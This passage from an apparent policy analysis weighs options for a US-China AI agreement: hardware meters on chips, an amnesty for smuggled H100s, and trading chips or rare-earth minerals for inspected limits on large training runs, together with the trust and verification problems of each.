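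Smuggled chips raise the same difficulty. A Chinese company that registered its smuggled H100s would give American prosecutors serial numbers that lead back to the sellers, and it might lose its suppliers. Owners would probably hide such chips unless the agreement included an amnesty. Support for an amnesty would be hard to win in Washington, where lawmakers are adding penalties and tracking rules because of smuggling.

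Delaying work on the meters is also risky. Ansari warns that developing them would take about as long as the period in which a few manufacturers could put them into nearly all advanced chips. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for China, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, at least two years before metered chips would be widespread on the schedule above. If Huawei's chips had no meters, China would have plenty of compute outside the system by then. The meters would therefore need designs that Huawei could use and both countries could examine.

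### Chips or minerals in exchange for safety

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers countries help with nuclear power if they give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would offer chips in the same way. Its agency would both spread the benefits of AI and inspect for dangerous training. The agreement could start with a register and random audits, and later add features inside the chips.

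It is doubtful that China would want the reward, since it resisted imports of both the H20 and the H200. Blackwell chips or EUV machines would be more attractive, but an EUV machine would help China make its own chips for years, even if it later expelled the inspectors. Rented compute would be easier to withdraw, but a buyer who fears being cut off would value it less for that reason.

China would have to trust the United States to keep supplying the chips. Washington has already stopped and restarted H20 sales. If the defence bill passes, a president could not offer Blackwells until mid-2028 without a change in the law. Congress would also gain power over advanced chip exports, which would make a deal harder to reach but perhaps more believable once Congress had approved it.

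The United States would have to trust that the chips stayed where China said they were. Delivering them in instalments would only partly limit the loss if China cheated, because 100,000 H200s from a single delivery could perform $10^{27}$ operations in less than ten months. So location checks and inspections would have to be working before the first shipment arrived.

China has so far used minerals to win trade concessions rather than safety commitments, but it could in principle offer steady supplies of yttrium and dysprosium if the United States accepted a limit on training. Minerals suit an exchange in instalments better than chips do, because factories use up yttrium and need more. Customs officers in both countries can count the shipments. The United States would still have to trust China's commerce ministry not to quietly slow export licences, as American officials accused it of doing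 in 2025. China would worry that the United States might fill its stockpiles and then resume training, because stockpiles that protect a safety policy from Chinese pressure would also make an American promise to China easier to break.

The deal would also help some companies and restrict others. Carmakers and toolmakers would get the minerals, while AI developers would give up their largest training runs. The developers would lobby against the deal, and the carmakers would become less anxious to defend it with each month of normal deliveries. New plants outside China, due from 2028, would reduce what China had to offer.

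Offering either kind of goods in return for inspections would tie the inspections to the rest of the trade relationship. In late 2026 the two governments were extending their truce by about two months at a time, and a dispute over soybeans or Taiwan could stop both deliveries and inspections. A reciprocal agreement would be less vulnerable to such disputes, because each side would accept the same training limit and admit the other's inspectors, and neither would owe the other goods. The United States would have to concede more, since it has more frontier data centres to open to inspectors and a lead to lose.
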